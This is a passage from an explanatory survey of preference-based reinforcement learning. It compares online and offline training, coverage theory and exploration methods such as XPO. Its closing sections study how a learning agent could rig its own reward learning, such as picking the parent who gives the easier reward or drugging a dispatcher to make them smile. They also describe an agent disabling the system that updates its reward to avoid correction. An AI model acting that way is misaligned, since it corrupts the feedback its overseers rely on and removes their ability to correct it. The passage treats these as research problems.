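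The runs with high predicted reward address the failure that Ibarz and colleagues saw. An agent that exploits a reward model will do whatever the model overrates, so a person who sees that behaviour in advance can correct the model. The first experiments used simulated users and fairly simple environments, including a two-dimensional world with traps. Rahtz and colleagues later got the method to work in three-dimensional environments with feedback entirely from real people.

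However, the imagined runs have to be realistic. If the learned model of the environment has solid ground where there is really a cliff, the person will approve a run that would end in a fall. The method reduces the danger of exploring under a wrong reward, but someone still has to collect data on where the cliffs are.

### Online training without new human feedback

In the Atari experiments, the agent's new behaviour always came with new judgements, but experiments on language models can separate the two. In online training, the model writes new answers, and often a reward model trained on old human comparisons ranks them. In that case, no person sees the new answers, so they add no information about what people want.

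Offline training skips the separate reward model. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), the most common offline method, the language model is its own reward model. In the simplest version, the score of an answer is

score = log(probability now / probability before training)

and training uses this score in the Bradley-Terry formula in place of r. This is cheaper than online training, because the model doesn't have to write anything while it learns.

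The score can improve even as the model becomes less likely to write the good answer. Suppose a good and a bad answer both start with a probability of 2%, and training reduces the good one to 1% and the bad one to 0.1%. The good answer is now half as likely as before and the bad one a twentieth as likely, so the formula gives a 91% chance that people prefer the good one. The model now ranks the pair correctly, but the lost 2.9 percentage points have gone to other answers, which nobody has compared.

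*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) is an influential early comparison. A large model, used in place of human judges, labelled four datasets of paired answers. The offline method trained a smaller model directly on these labels. The online method used them to train a reward model, which then ranked the answers that the smaller model wrote during training. Both methods used the same loss function, which is closely related to DPO's.

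Online training reached a higher peak quality on all four datasets and generally did better when both models had moved equally far from their starting point. Under both methods, quality rose and then fell as training continued, because neither the reward model nor the fixed dataset matched the judge exactly.

To find the cause, Tang and colleagues then saved every answer from an online run with its label, shuffled the collection and used it for offline training. In the original order, these data would have reproduced the online run exactly. After shuffling, the data gave little improvement over ordinary offline training on three of the four datasets, but nearly closed the gap with online training on the fourth. A little shuffling did no harm. The variety of the answers therefore can't be the whole explanation, and it seems to help if each answer comes from roughly the current version of the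 model.

Skill at ranking answers didn't explain the difference either. The offline models picked the better of two dataset answers 60–70% of the time and the online models less than half the time, yet the online models wrote better answers. Both methods made good answers from the dataset less likely, offline training more clearly so, much as in the example with 1% and 0.1%. The trained models had only 770 million parameters, so the exact sizes of these effects may not apply to current systems.

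### Why the same comparisons can lead to different results

The benefit of online training is surprising, since the reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons that trained it. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues prove in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) that online training shouldn't help under ideal conditions. Suppose a reward model gives two answers scores of 2 and 1, which means it predicts a 73% chance that people prefer the first. An optimal language model with a bonus for varied answers writes each answer with a probability proportional to exp(score), so it writes the first 2.7 times as often as the second. Putting the logarithms of those probabilities into the Bradley-Terry formula gives 73% again, so the language model makes the same predictions as the reward model. If the reward model is the best possible fit to the comparisons,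 so is the language model, and offline training could have found it directly.

The proof assumes perfect optimisation and that reward models and language models can represent the same preferences. To test which assumption fails in practice, Swamy and colleagues trained models to summarise text. They used DPO for both offline and online training, with the same settings and starting model. The reward model was the same network with one extra layer. In the online version, the model wrote 25 summaries of each text, and the ones the reward model scored highest and lowest became the new training pair.

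Online training still won. In a series of tests with different amounts of preference data, GPT-4o preferred its summaries often enough to give it a lead of roughly 10 to 12 percentage points. A round of online training even improved a model that had already finished offline training on the same comparisons. Swamy and colleagues tested several possible reasons:

| Possible reason | Test | Result |
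|---|---|---|
| Online training takes more steps | Give offline training a second pass through the data | Online training still did better with the same number of steps |
| More answers make the search easier | Nearly triple the data for online training by adding new texts | Almost no improvement |
| Reward models make better use of varied data | Train both methods on answers from a single model | An online round still improved the offline model |
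| Reward models predict preferences better | Compare predictions on unseen pairs from the same dataset | Reward models were more accurate, but this doesn't explain why |

Their preferred explanation is that checking an answer is often simpler than producing one. They give the example of a maze, where a learner needs to see only a few good routes to work out that a route should reach the exit without going through walls. The learner needs to know which way to turn at every point if it is to learn the policy directly.

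If neural networks need fewer examples to learn simple rules than complicated ones, the comparisons may be enough to find a good reward model but not enough to find a good policy directly. Online training then has to search only among policies that are optimal for some simple reward, while offline training searches among all policies. The new answers generated during online training help the learner work out what the reward model implies, but they add no information about people's preferences.

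In support of this, a much smaller reward model chose the best of several summaries almost as well as a reward model the size of the language model. Cai and colleagues' critic for maths problems also fits the idea, since it could pick out better answers than the model usually wrote.

The explanation also makes a prediction that could have failed. If checking is no simpler than writing, online training should lose its advantage. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways:

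- **Two-word summaries.** Writing two words takes almost no planning, so finding a good policy should be about as easy as finding a good reward. A round of online training added about one percentage point at most.
- **Matching a reference.** The researchers replaced the judge with ROUGE-L, which measures how many of the words in a particular human-written summary also appear, in the same order, in the model's. Judging by this standard requires knowing the reference summary, and anyone who knows it can simply copy it. Online training didn't help here, although another pass of offline training helped slightly, so there was still room to improve.

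Both results match the prediction, but each has another possible explanation. A two-word summary gives the model few chances to drift into unfamiliar sequences, which would also reduce the benefit of practising on its own answers. In the other test, the reward model had to predict an unseen reference, and training under a poor reward model might fail for that reason alone. The explanation being tested also predicts that the gap should vanish with unlimited data. The gap didn't shrink over the range tested, which Swamy and colleagues take to mean that learning to summarise directly would need far more comparisons than they had.

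Coverage of possible answers may also contribute to the gap, as Song and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Importance of Online Data*, but Swamy and colleagues doubt that it explains all of it.

### Whether checking is always simpler

Theory supports the idea in some settings. *Learn from What We HAVE* (2025) cites a theorem by Setlur and colleagues that applies when experts solve the same problem in different ways. With n examples, the loss from learning a verifier can shrink as 1/n, while the loss from imitation shrinks only as 1/√n.

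The advantage of checking over generating is less clear for facts. A model that doesn't know the capital of a country may be no better at recognising it than at naming it, and earlier work on one set of factual questions found no advantage for checking. *The Future of Facts* (2026) used invented facts to control what a model had seen in training, and found a reliable advantage for checking, but only within a certain range of exposure to the facts. Other researchers have documented tasks where models are better at generating than at checking.

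A check can also be easy to learn but not good enough to optimise against. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) argues that only formal areas such as proofs, programs and games currently have checks that are easy to run, accurate and hard to exploit. In its simulation, when a verifier's scores had a correlation of 0.5 with true quality, using them to choose the best of 4,096 answers improved quality only half as much as using a perfect verifier.

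### Later comparisons

Newer experiments don't all favour online training. In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026), the small model Llama-3.2-3B had an average test score of 6.33 before preference training, 6.45 after DPO, and, with two online methods, 6.36 after GRPO and 6.23 after PPO. None of these methods changed the score much, so the results may reflect the training data or the benchmark more than the effect of online training.

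*Towards Understanding the Benefits of Online Imitation Learning* presents a clearer challenge, although it concerns imitation instead of preferences. When the student model could represent the expert's policy, offline training already matched the expert on the arithmetic game Countdown and on reasoning tasks. Online training had a provable advantage when the student couldn't represent the policy. In the results on behaviour cloning, the benefits of interaction also depended on whether the learner could copy its demonstrator.

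Some of the largest reported advantages come from combining online practice with extra feedback. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) compares DPO with GRPO for adjusting sound settings. With little pressure to stay near the starting model, DPO often broke the required output format, while GRPO never did. But GRPO received a penalty for every answer in the wrong format, whereas DPO saw only a fixed set of preferred and rejected answers, so the experiment shows the value of practising with a format checker rather than of practice alone.

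Results in speech synthesis are similarly mixed. In *Align2Speak* (2025), online training with automatic scoring made the generated voice clearly more similar to the target speaker's than offline DPO did. It also reduced the character error rate from 0.89% to 0.56%, but the confidence intervals overlap. When both models used an additional technique for steering the output, their error rates were almost equal (0.55% and 0.53%).

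The boundary between the two approaches has also blurred. Tang and colleagues found that offline training improved when its data came from a model close to the one being trained. *OffSeeker* (2026) uses such data to train a research agent. The starting model attempts each task several times, an evaluator scores the attempts, and pairing each of the two best with each of the two worst gives four comparisons. DPO then trains the agent on about 21,000 of these comparisons with no further interaction. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) allows any degree between offline and online training by updating the model that writes the answers only once every s training steps, with s = 1 being fully online.

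### Adding new judgements during training

Online training with a fixed reward model can't correct that model's mistakes. *Ultra-DPO* (2026) notes that the labels can be wrong even when all the answers come from the current model, so online DPO inherits the reward model's bias. Correcting the bias requires new judgements, as it did in Hero and Private Eye.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tests this for language models by repeatedly retraining the reward model, using a more reliable model in place of human judges. Each round brought the reward model closer to the judge and reduced the harm from optimising it too hard. The improvement began to level off after three rounds, and the harm never disappeared completely.

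Collecting new judgements during training can also reduce the total human feedback needed. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) update the reward model and the language model together as new choices arrive, and select answers whose comparison should be most informative. With fewer than 20,000 labels, their method matched offline training on 200,000. Extrapolating from these smaller runs, they expect a thousandfold reduction at a million labels. Collecting judgements during training isn't the only reason for the tenfold reduction, because the method also changes how the reward model represents uncertainty and how the language model learns from its scores.

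## How the starting policy limits what exploration finds

A learner gets feedback only on behaviour it produces, whether the feedback comes from a person, a verifier or a learned critic such as RARO's. Suppose the courier's starting policy takes the right road once in 10,000 trips. At ten trips a day, the courier will go nearly three years on average before taking that road and getting any feedback on it.

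### Measuring coverage

If a policy produces the best answer with probability p, the chance of seeing it at least once in N attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With p = 0.0001, the learner needs about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success. With p = 0.01, it needs about 300.

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, express the same idea as a coverage coefficient:

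C = max over prompts x and answers y of π\*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)

π_ref is the starting policy, and π\* is the target policy that training is meant to reach. A large coefficient C means that the starting policy covers the target poorly. For example, if the target produces the best answer half the time and the starting policy produces it 0.01% of the time, C is at least 5,000.

The target is usually a compromise between high reward and staying close to the starting policy. Training maximises

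average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where the KL divergence measures how far the new policy has moved and β sets the penalty for moving. The best policy by this standard multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(reward/β) and then rescales the results to add up to 1. C can therefore never exceed exp(R/β), where R is the largest possible reward. With R = 1, this limit is about 22,000 for β = 0.1 and 485 million for β = 0.05. A weaker penalty lets the model move further, but it may then have to find answers that it almost never writes.

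*When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) uses a coefficient based on occupancy for tasks with many steps. The coefficient is the largest ratio, across all steps, states and actions, of how often the target policy takes an action in a state to how often the data-collecting policy does.

Good coverage of each step doesn't guarantee good coverage of the whole task. Suppose a lock has 20 switches, and the data come from someone who set them at random. Each correct setting appears in half of the attempts, so the coefficient is 2. But the full combination appears about once in a million attempts, and the only feedback is whether the lock opened. Ren and Xie prove that for all-or-nothing tasks with H steps, a learner with fixed data can need on the order of 2^H attempts, even when the coefficient stays constant. If a light showed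 the first wrong switch, a learner that could make its own attempts would open the lock within 21 tries.

Much stronger guarantees are possible when the score for a run is the sum of the rewards at each step. Ren and Xie's method needs only the total for each run, and its loss is of order H²√(C/n) for n runs. Because the total doesn't show which steps earned the reward, this loss is a factor of H larger than it would be if the method saw every reward.

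### What fixed comparisons need to cover

Coverage also helps explain why online training can beat offline training on the same human comparisons. Song and colleagues distinguish global coverage, which bounds the coefficient for every possible policy, from local coverage, which bounds it only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the starting policy. Global coverage requires the starting policy to give every possible answer at least some minimum probability.

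Global coverage is unrealistic for long texts. The probabilities of all answers add up to 1, so the global coefficient is at least the number of possible answers. Even for two-word answers from a vocabulary of 10,000 words, that number is 100 million.

Song and colleagues prove that DPO needs global coverage, while online training with a reward model needs only local coverage. Both guarantees bound the loss at order C√ε, where ε is the learned reward's average squared error on the starting policy's answers. C can be much smaller for online training because the penalty keeps the policy in a region where the reward model has data.

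DPO can fail by shifting probability to an answer that appears in no comparison. Suppose there are three possible answers, A, B and C, and only A and B are compared. The starting policy produces only A and B, and the target policy produces A 60% of the time and B 40%. If β is 0.1 and DPO's implied rewards for A and B are both 0.01 too low, the error multiplies both probabilities by exp(−0.1), reducing them to about 54% and 36%. The remaining 10% or so goes to C. The comparisons can't correct this because the difference between the implied rewards for A and B is still exactly right.

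Under the objective above, this policy is infinitely bad, because the KL divergence is infinite when a policy writes something the starting policy never would. The infinity comes from the penalty rather than from any loss of reward, so C might still be a good answer. The problem is that nothing in DPO's data limits how much probability goes to such unjudged answers.

An online learner detects the change as soon as it writes C. Song and colleagues used this in a hybrid method that trains on fixed comparisons with DPO but measures the penalty on fresh, unlabelled answers, so it needs no new information about what people prefer. With GPT-4 as the judge, the hybrid raised the win rate on a summarising task from 42.2% to 46.4% for a 1.4-billion-parameter model and from 44.4% to 50.5% for a 2.8-billion-parameter one. Full online training with PPO still had a higher win rate.

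### How one batch improves the next

When new labels arrive during training, the learner can also improve its coverage as it goes. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, analyse this for on-policy DPO. (They are not the Kim and colleagues who studied declared bounds on demonstrators.) The method repeats four steps:

1. The current model writes two answers to each prompt in a batch.
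2. A judge picks the better answer in each pair.
3. DPO fits the model to these comparisons, still measuring its changes from the original starting policy.
4. The updated model writes the next batch.

The theory makes strong assumptions. The judge's choices must follow the Bradley-Terry formula under the true reward. The policy can change only through a weighted sum of d known features of each answer, which is roughly like training only the last layer of a network. A weight vector of length at most R must reproduce the target policy exactly. The target's answers must vary in every feature, and coverage must not change too erratically as the policy moves away from the target.

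Kim and colleagues' coverage coefficient compares how much the features vary under the target with how much they vary under the current policy. It is never larger than the ratio of probabilities and can be much smaller. A learner can find out something about a rare answer from common answers that share its features.

To bring the error in the weights down to ε, the two approaches need the following numbers of comparisons, leaving out constants and smaller logarithmic factors:

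- **Offline:** at least C/ε²
- **On-policy:** the larger of R²/ε² and C ln(R/ε)

Suppose C = 20,000 and R = 10. For an error of 0.1, the offline learner needs 2 million comparisons and the on-policy learner needs about 92,000. For an error of 0.01, they need 200 million and 1 million. At this smaller error, R²/ε² is the larger of the two on-policy terms, so the on-policy total no longer grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε. It is still far below the offline total because it doesn't multiply C, which measures how poor the coverage is, by 1/ε².

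The saving comes from a feedback effect. After each round, the squared error is roughly C/n, where n is the batch size and C is the coefficient of the policy that wrote the batch. A smaller error means a policy closer to the target, which gives the next batch a smaller C. In the worst case Kim and colleagues allow, C is e^(2r) at a distance r from the target. With that formula, all constants set to 1 and 1,000 comparisons per round, a learner that starts at a distance of 4 makes this progress:

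| Round | Distance before | Coverage coefficient | Distance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2,981 | 1.73 |
| 2 | 1.73 | 31.6 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 1.43 | 0.04 |

An offline learner would still be at a distance of about 1 after the same 3,000 comparisons, and would need about 2 million to reach 0.04. The real constants are large, so the example shows the pattern rather than how many labels an actual model would need. Kim and colleagues use the same analysis to suggest large batches early, when coverage is poor, and again at the end, when the aim is precision.

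They also show that much of the benefit can come from choosing the data well. Their designed sampler draws half of each batch from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution over prompts and answers. They choose this distribution before training so that its comparisons are informative about every feature. The learner then needs only two rounds and on the order of dR²/ε² comparisons, a number that doesn't depend on C.

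This approach requires calculating the best mixture of answers for every prompt, which means knowing the features of all possible answers, including those the starting model would almost never write. This is feasible for a short list of options, but for essays or proofs, most of the difficulty is in finding the unusual answers.

### Testing on-policy DPO

Kim and colleagues first compared on-policy and offline DPO on summaries, using a 1.4-billion-parameter model. The on-policy version ran for five rounds, each with new summaries and labels, while the offline version made five passes over the first round's data. The on-policy model improved quickly, but the offline model soon stopped improving and got worse after its first pass.

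They then trained an 8-billion-parameter chat model. The starting model had a win rate of 32.0% on the AlpacaEval benchmark, adjusted for answer length. Offline DPO raised this to 41.3% after three passes. On-policy DPO reached 39.8% after one round, 43.2% after two and 45.4% after three.

These results fit the theory but don't isolate the effect of better coverage, because the on-policy learner also saw more distinct labeled answers. A fairer comparison would give the offline learner as many distinct pairs, all generated by the starting model. The labels also came from a fixed reward model instead of people, so neither learner's data could show where that reward model was wrong.

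More rounds don't always improve the model. An earlier method, REBEL, measures each round's changes from the latest model instead of the original one, so the effect of the reward compounds if each round solves its problem perfectly. With β = 0.1, if an answer's reward is 0.1 higher than a rival's, its probability relative to the rival's grows by a factor of 2.7 in one round and 148 in five. The model gradually settles on a single answer and stops exploring. In Kim and colleagues' test, REBEL's score peaked at 43.8% in the third round and fell to 42.9% by the fifth. A version that corrected for the compounding rose to 44.1%, although the differences are small.

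### Demonstrations as a starting point

Demonstrations can improve coverage before exploration begins. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent learned nothing from comparisons until it had demonstrations to start from. *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Macuglia, Friedrich and Ramponi, 2025) calculates how much demonstrations can help. Its method, BRIDGE, clones the demonstrator and estimates how the environment responds to actions. It then defines a set of policies around the cloned one that should include the demonstrator's. It asks a person to compare runs by different policies in this set, choosing the pairs it is most uncertain about.

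The size of the region shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of demonstrations. The total reward lost during T rounds of comparisons is at most of order

√T × √log(1 + T/n) + √T / √(nγ)

where γ is the lowest probability with which the demonstrator visits any pair of state and action that it visits at all. With T = 100 and γ = 0.01, the expression is about 18 for 100 demonstrations and 2 for 10,000, leaving out constants.

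Macuglia and colleagues tested BRIDGE on two small discrete-state tasks and two simulated robots, with 20 runs of each. BRIDGE lost less total reward than either cloning alone or learning from preferences without demonstrations.

However, the theorem assumes that the demonstrator is optimal. The loss approaches zero because all the policies left inside the boundary behave almost exactly like the demonstrator. If the demonstrator always takes the left road but another road is better, more demonstrations tighten the boundary around going left until it excludes the better road. Macuglia and colleagues found in their tests that performance depends on the size of the region inside the boundary, and they warn that too small a region can exclude the best policy.

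Demonstrations therefore improve coverage of what the demonstrator does, but they can stop the learner from exploring anything else. Whether the benefit outweighs this limit depends on the demonstrator. A surgeon's records might be an excellent reason not to explore widely, but the courier's record of one familiar road doesn't justify exploring so little.

### When the best answer almost never appears

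A policy can fail to improve even when it learns from fresh answers compared by an honest judge. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) proves this with a task that has two possible answers. The starting policy almost always writes the worse one, so when it writes a pair for comparison, both answers are almost always the same. Comparing an answer with itself gives no information about which of the two possible answers is better, so it provides no basis for changing the policy.

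They prove that online DPO can stay at least 1/8 short of the best achievable score for

½ exp(1/(8β))

rounds. This is about 134,000 rounds for β = 0.01 and 36 billion for β = 0.005. Offline DPO fails for the same reason.

Kim and colleagues' faster rate doesn't avoid this problem, because their first batch must also be at least of order C. On-policy learning improves quickly once the starting policy produces something informative, but reaching that point can take a long time.

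*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict the lower bound. It proves that a learner needs no special exploration when its objective includes the KL penalty. The learner can use the policy it currently estimates to be best and compare that policy's answers with the starting policy's. Its total loss then grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds.

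But the bound also contains a factor of exp(1/β). For β = 1, this factor is 2.7, and simple sampling works well because the target is close to the starting policy. For β = 0.05, it is 485 million, and the guarantee is useless in practice. Wu and colleagues' result therefore applies mainly when the learner can stay close to the starting policy, whereas Xie and colleagues study learners that have to move far from it.

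### Exploring on purpose

Xie and colleagues' own method, XPO, adds a reason to try unfamiliar answers. In each round, the current policy writes one answer and the starting policy writes another. A judge compares them, and the learner then picks the policy that minimises

DPO loss + α × (sum of log π(y) over the starting policy's answers y)

The added term is smaller when the new policy gives less probability to answers the starting policy has already written. Among policies that fit the comparisons about equally well, XPO therefore favors those that are more likely to write different answers. The number α controls the strength of this effect.

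In the task with two answers, every policy fits comparisons between identical answers equally well. The added term breaks the tie by moving probability to the other answer, so the learner soon tries it. If the judge prefers the first answer, the DPO loss moves probability back to it. Under the same principle, the courier would try both the right road and the costly middle road.

Under the feature assumptions above, XPO needs on the order of d²/ε² comparisons, however badly the starting policy covers the best answer. With d = 10 features and ε = 0.1, this is about 10,000 comparisons, ignoring constant factors. In a small experiment with language models, XPO matched other versions of online DPO with significantly less preference data. The experiment was only a proof of concept and gives little evidence about how XPO behaves in very large models.

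A learner that needs fewer judgements must still find good answers. Foster and colleagues consider learners that can discover an answer's features only by having a model write it. They construct a task in which a single hidden answer earns a high reward. A learner can search the policy's possible settings until one happens to favour that answer, which takes exponentially long when there are many features. Alternatively, it can draw answers from the starting policy until the hidden one appears, which takes about C attempts.

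When there are enough features, any learner that avoids asking about a large share of all possible answers must therefore draw a number of samples at least of order

min(C, exp(R/β))

This is consistent with XPO needing few comparisons, because nobody knows how to solve its optimisation problem efficiently in general. Foster and colleagues prove that no method of this type can be efficient in both judgements and computation if it explores only with ordinary policies from the chosen class.

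Their alternative, SpannerSampling, still has to generate a number of answers that grows with C, but the number that someone has to judge doesn't grow with C. It first draws many pairs of answers from the starting policy and collects rewards only for pairs that differ in ways earlier pairs don't cover. It then fits a reward model and uses it to filter further answers from the starting policy, ignoring predictions about features on which it has too little data.

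If the starting policy gives the best answer a probability of 0.0001, it must sample about 30,000 answers to have a 95% chance of producing it. A computer can generate that many overnight, but few people would be willing to check them all. Starting from a policy that makes the best answer more likely can therefore save a lot of work, though it saves less when a test suite can check each answer with almost no effort.

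Exploring one step at a time can reduce the computation as well. Suppose the best answer consists of 20 choices, and the starting model makes each correctly half the time. It writes the whole answer correctly about once in a million attempts, but the ratio for each choice is only 2. Foster and colleagues give an algorithm whose computation depends on the ratio for single steps, provided the learner can restart from partial answers and the value of a partial answer has a simple form. The second condition excludes cases like the lock that gives no feedback until all its switches are right.

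### New abilities or better use of old ones

Researchers disagree about whether training with a verifier teaches language models to solve new problems or makes them more reliable on problems they could already solve. In this training, a model writes many attempts at a problem, a program checks the final answers, and reinforcement learning makes the correct attempts more likely, which it can't do if no attempt is correct.

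Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, started the current dispute by giving models many chances at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is correct. A made-up example with two problems shows why k matters:

| Model | Success per attempt, problem A | Success per attempt, problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
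|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 20% | 1% | 10.5% | 96.2% |
| After reinforcement learning | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is much better for a user who asks once, but a user with time for 256 attempts and a reliable way to check them is better off with the original.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in several families of models, on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the original models overtook them when both were given tens or hundreds. On the mathematics benchmark Minerva, an original model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 percentage points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts. As training continued, the share of problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) rose, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell. The trained models'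 reasoning was already fairly likely under the original models.

Lucky guesses could inflate the original models' scores, since a model can get the right number by the wrong method. The researchers therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable problems in a set of school arithmetic questions. The original model produced at least one valid solution to 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. Guessing is also unlikely to explain the programming results, because a program has to pass a set of tests to count as correct.

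By contrast, models trained on a stronger teacher's answers in Yue and colleagues' comparison could solve problems that the original model couldn't solve even with many attempts. This fits the theory, because a teacher can show a solution that the student would almost never find. Results are therefore hard to interpret when training combines demonstrations with exploration, because a model may learn a new skill from the demonstrations and only become more reliable at it through exploration.

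The study is strong evidence that the verifier training it examined mostly sharpened existing abilities, but weaker evidence of a general limit, because the models had at most 32 billion parameters and came from the early period of this type of training. Yue and colleagues describe their findings as a limit of current methods, and suggest more training, better exploration and tasks with several rounds of interaction.

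Whether an ability counts as new also depends on the number of attempts allowed. As Yue and colleagues acknowledge, even random typing would eventually produce a correct solution. Suppose training raises a model's success rate on a problem from one in a billion to one in two. The original model's chance of solving it within 1,024 attempts is about one in a million, so the problem would almost certainly count as newly solvable under pass@1,024. With several billion attempts, it would count as an old ability, though for practical purposes a model that needs that many attempts can hardly solve the problem.

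*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (June 2026), a reply, accepts pass@k as a test but argues that reinforcement learning can move the boundary. It attributes the limit to standard training, which gets no useful signal from problems the model never solves. It counts the boundary as moved if the trained model can solve a problem that the original model couldn't solve with the same large number of attempts.

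A curriculum that starts with easier tasks could provide the missing signal. Suppose a hard problem requires two steps, and the model gets each right once in 1,000 attempts. It then solves the whole problem about once in a million attempts. If it first practises each step separately until it succeeds half the time, it should solve the whole problem in about a quarter of its attempts. The model practises only tasks it can already sometimes do, but it learns to solve a problem it almost never solved before.

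Kim and colleagues' theory similarly suggests that if rare answers share features with common ones, learning from the common ones can make the rare ones likely enough to appear in the next batch. The theory also implies that this might fail if a problem shares nothing useful with those the model can solve, or if training concentrates on a few rewarded methods and removes the variety the model would need. Which case is typical probably depends on the tasks chosen and on how much variety training preserves.

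Recent mathematics shows that AI systems can find things no demonstrator has shown them. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes an AI-generated refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which OpenAI released in October 2026 with a proof verified by the checker Lean. The hypothesis held that 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether many small logical conditions can all be true at once, requires exponential time. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents a separate refutation, whose core algorithm an internal Claude model found with no human input. No such algorithm was known, so the models could not have copied one. But these results don't isolate what exploration during training contributed. The models had also learned from human mathematics, and a system with a proof checker can make many attempts after training and keep the one that works.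 To isolate the effect of exploration, researchers would have to give the same model, as it was before reinforcement learning, the same checker and number of attempts.

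## How feedback can mislead the learner

Exploration helps the courier only if the feedback depends on the road it tried. Suppose the courier takes a road and then asks a dispatcher to judge the trip. If it can pick a dispatcher who approves every trip, or hide that it drove through a garden, the judgement depends partly on how the courier obtained it and may be wrong about the road.

### Agents that can choose what they learn

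In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) study an agent that pursues its reward function while still learning what it is. Such an agent may steer the learning towards a reward that is easy to earn. In their example, a child asks one parent which career to aim for and accepts the answer. The example assumes that success is easier in banking than in medicine, so the banker reward function gives 10 and the doctor reward function gives 1.

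If the child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father will say "doctor", it asks its mother and gets a reward of 10. It learns nothing about which career is right, because it already knew what each parent would say.

A learning process assigns a probability P(R | h) to each reward function R after each complete history h of actions and observations. The process is riggable if the agent's policy can change the average reward function it expects to end up with. It is unriggable if, from any point onwards, this average is the same for every policy π:

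Σ P(h | π) × P(R | h) × R, summed over all h and R

A stricter property is being uninfluenceable, which means that the reward function depends only on facts about the environment that the agent can discover but not change. There must be a fixed rule P(R | μ) for each possible environment μ, such that

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h), summed over all μ

The history then matters only as evidence about which environment the agent is in. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable process can still be influenceable, as the child's case shows.

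| What the child believes | Riggable | Influenceable | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its parents agree, with equal chances of either career | No | No | Either parent reveals the same fact |
| Each parent's answer is a separate coin toss | No | Yes | The chance of "banker" is 50% whomever it asks, but if the parents disagree, its choice of parent decides the career |
| Its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor" | Yes | Yes | It can pick the answer it wants |

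An unriggable process can still lead an agent to behave badly. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if its side wins. Before the toss, the agent can reverse the rule so that it is rewarded if the other side wins. The chance that the agent will be rewarded for a white win is 50% whether or not it reverses the rule, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will reverse the rule, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

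A riggable learning process can also make an agent sacrifice reward under every reward function it might learn. If asking the mother lowers the reward by 1 under both reward functions, the child still asks her, because it would then get 10 − 1 = 9, compared with 1 after asking its father. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never makes this kind of sacrifice.

In another experiment, agents learned in a small grid where money and a stethoscope each lay one step from the start, and every step reduced the reward by 0.1. When both parents would have said "doctor" if asked, the agent learned not to ask. Without an answer, it still gave the banking reward half the weight, so it took the money and expected a reward of 4.9. Under the doctor reward, it earned −0.1, but it could have earned 0.9 by taking the stethoscope.

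### What prevention costs

One remedy is to base the reward on something the agent can't affect. Armstrong and colleagues imagine telling an agent to maximise the reward function that someone will put in an envelope in an hour. The agent can rig this by putting its own function in the envelope. If the instruction instead refers to the function people would have written had they never switched the agent on, this doesn't help, because the agent's function is no evidence of theirs.

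The same method can make any learning process uninfluenceable. The designers choose a default policy, and the agent tries to work out which reward function it would have learned by following that policy. In the grid, the default was to ask the mother. When the parents' answers were independent, the ordinary agent asked the father, who was nearer. It expected a reward of 5.2 but earned only 2.45 by the mother's standard, while the agent with the default earned 5.0.

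The drawback is that designers have to settle a lot in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable. Yet being able to correct the process later is one of the main reasons for using feedback.

An uninfluenceable process also doesn't ensure that the agent treats people well. Suppose the agent's reward is fixed as the number of times the dispatcher smiles. The agent can't influence which reward function it has, so the process is uninfluenceable, but the agent has a strong reason to drug the dispatcher to make them smile.

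### Agents that resist correction

Rohin Shah favours giving AI systems continuing feedback about what people want, but one of his three warnings about it concerns an agent that always acts on its current estimate of the reward. Suppose the courier believes that the left road is worth 6 and the right road −4. If a dispatcher might persuade it to go right, then by its current estimate the conversation could reduce its reward by 10 per trip. Disabling the system that updates its reward estimate would therefore look like a good plan to the courier.

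Shah replies that in such a design the goal comes from the person. The person and the AI together might pursue it effectively without the AI having a fixed goal of its own to protect. One possible way to achieve this is reward uncertainty, where the agent maintains several candidate reward functions and treats what people say as evidence about which is correct.

Suppose the courier thinks the road on the right is equally likely to be worth 10 or −4. Going left earns 6, and going right earns 3 on average. If the courier first asks a reliable dispatcher, it can go right when that road is worth 10 and left otherwise, for an average of 8. Asking therefore earns it 2 more per trip than always going left, which gives it a reason to keep the dispatcher available.

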